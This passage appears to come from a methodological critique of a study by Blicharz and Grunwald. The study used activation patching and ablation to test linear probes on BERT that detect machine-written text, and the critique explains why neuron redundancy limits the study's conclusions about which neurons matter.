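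In one example, the probe gave a human news article a 0.7% probability of being machine-written. After the researchers copied in 62 activations from an article by Cohere's model, the probability rose to 65.4%. With the same set of donor texts, the probe's label changed from human to machine-written for 47 of 750 human texts.

#### Why redundancy gives this pattern

Suppose a probe adds up 100 equally useful neurons. Each contributes −1 for a typical human text and +1 for a typical machine-written one, so the totals are −100 and +100, and the prediction changes at zero. Patching ten selected neurons in a typical human text changes their contribution from −10 to +10 and raises the total to −80. Averaging them out changes their contribution to 0 and raises the total to −90. Neither changes the prediction, because the other 90 neurons still contribute −90.

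A borderline human text might have a total of −15, of which the selected neurons contribute −10. Patching raises the total to +5 and flips the prediction, while averaging raises it only to −5, which leaves the prediction unchanged. If the ten selected neurons were the only ones with any signal, patching would flip the prediction for nearly every text, and averaging would reduce the probe to chance accuracy.

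The two measures also count changes differently. The flip rate counts every prediction that changes in the chosen direction, while the loss of accuracy is net, so predictions that become correct offset some that become wrong. A flip rate of 1.23% therefore can't be compared directly with a loss of 0.03 points, even for the same neurons.

Blicharz and Grunwald describe the signal as "easy to inject, hard to erase". Their results fit "hard to erase" better than "easy to inject", since patching left more than 90% of the predictions unchanged for every generator. They also conclude that the selected neurons are sufficient to drive the probe's predictions, but this is true only for some texts. For most texts, the unpatched neurons outweighed the patched ones.

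The advantage over random neurons is also limited evidence that the L1 set has a special role. The L1 probe chose neurons whose activations differ between human and machine-written text, and the researchers trained the L2 probe on the same labels, so copying those activations should change the L2 probe's output more than copying those of random neurons. A better test would compare the L1 set with random draws from the other individually informative neurons.

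#### Whose predictions changed?

Both tests show how a probe responds to changes in its inputs. Blicharz and Grunwald saved BERT's activations and edited them without running BERT again. If they changed a neuron in layer 3, the saved activations from layers 4 to 12 stayed the same, although the change would affect those layers in BERT itself. Because the probe is linear, its weights and the saved activations are enough to calculate every flip exactly.

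The results therefore don't show which neurons BERT uses. BERT was trained to predict missing words and whether one passage follows another, and it has no output that labels a text as machine-written. To test whether BERT uses the selected neurons, the researchers would have to change them while it processes a text and compare the effect on its word predictions with the effect of changing other neurons by the same amount.
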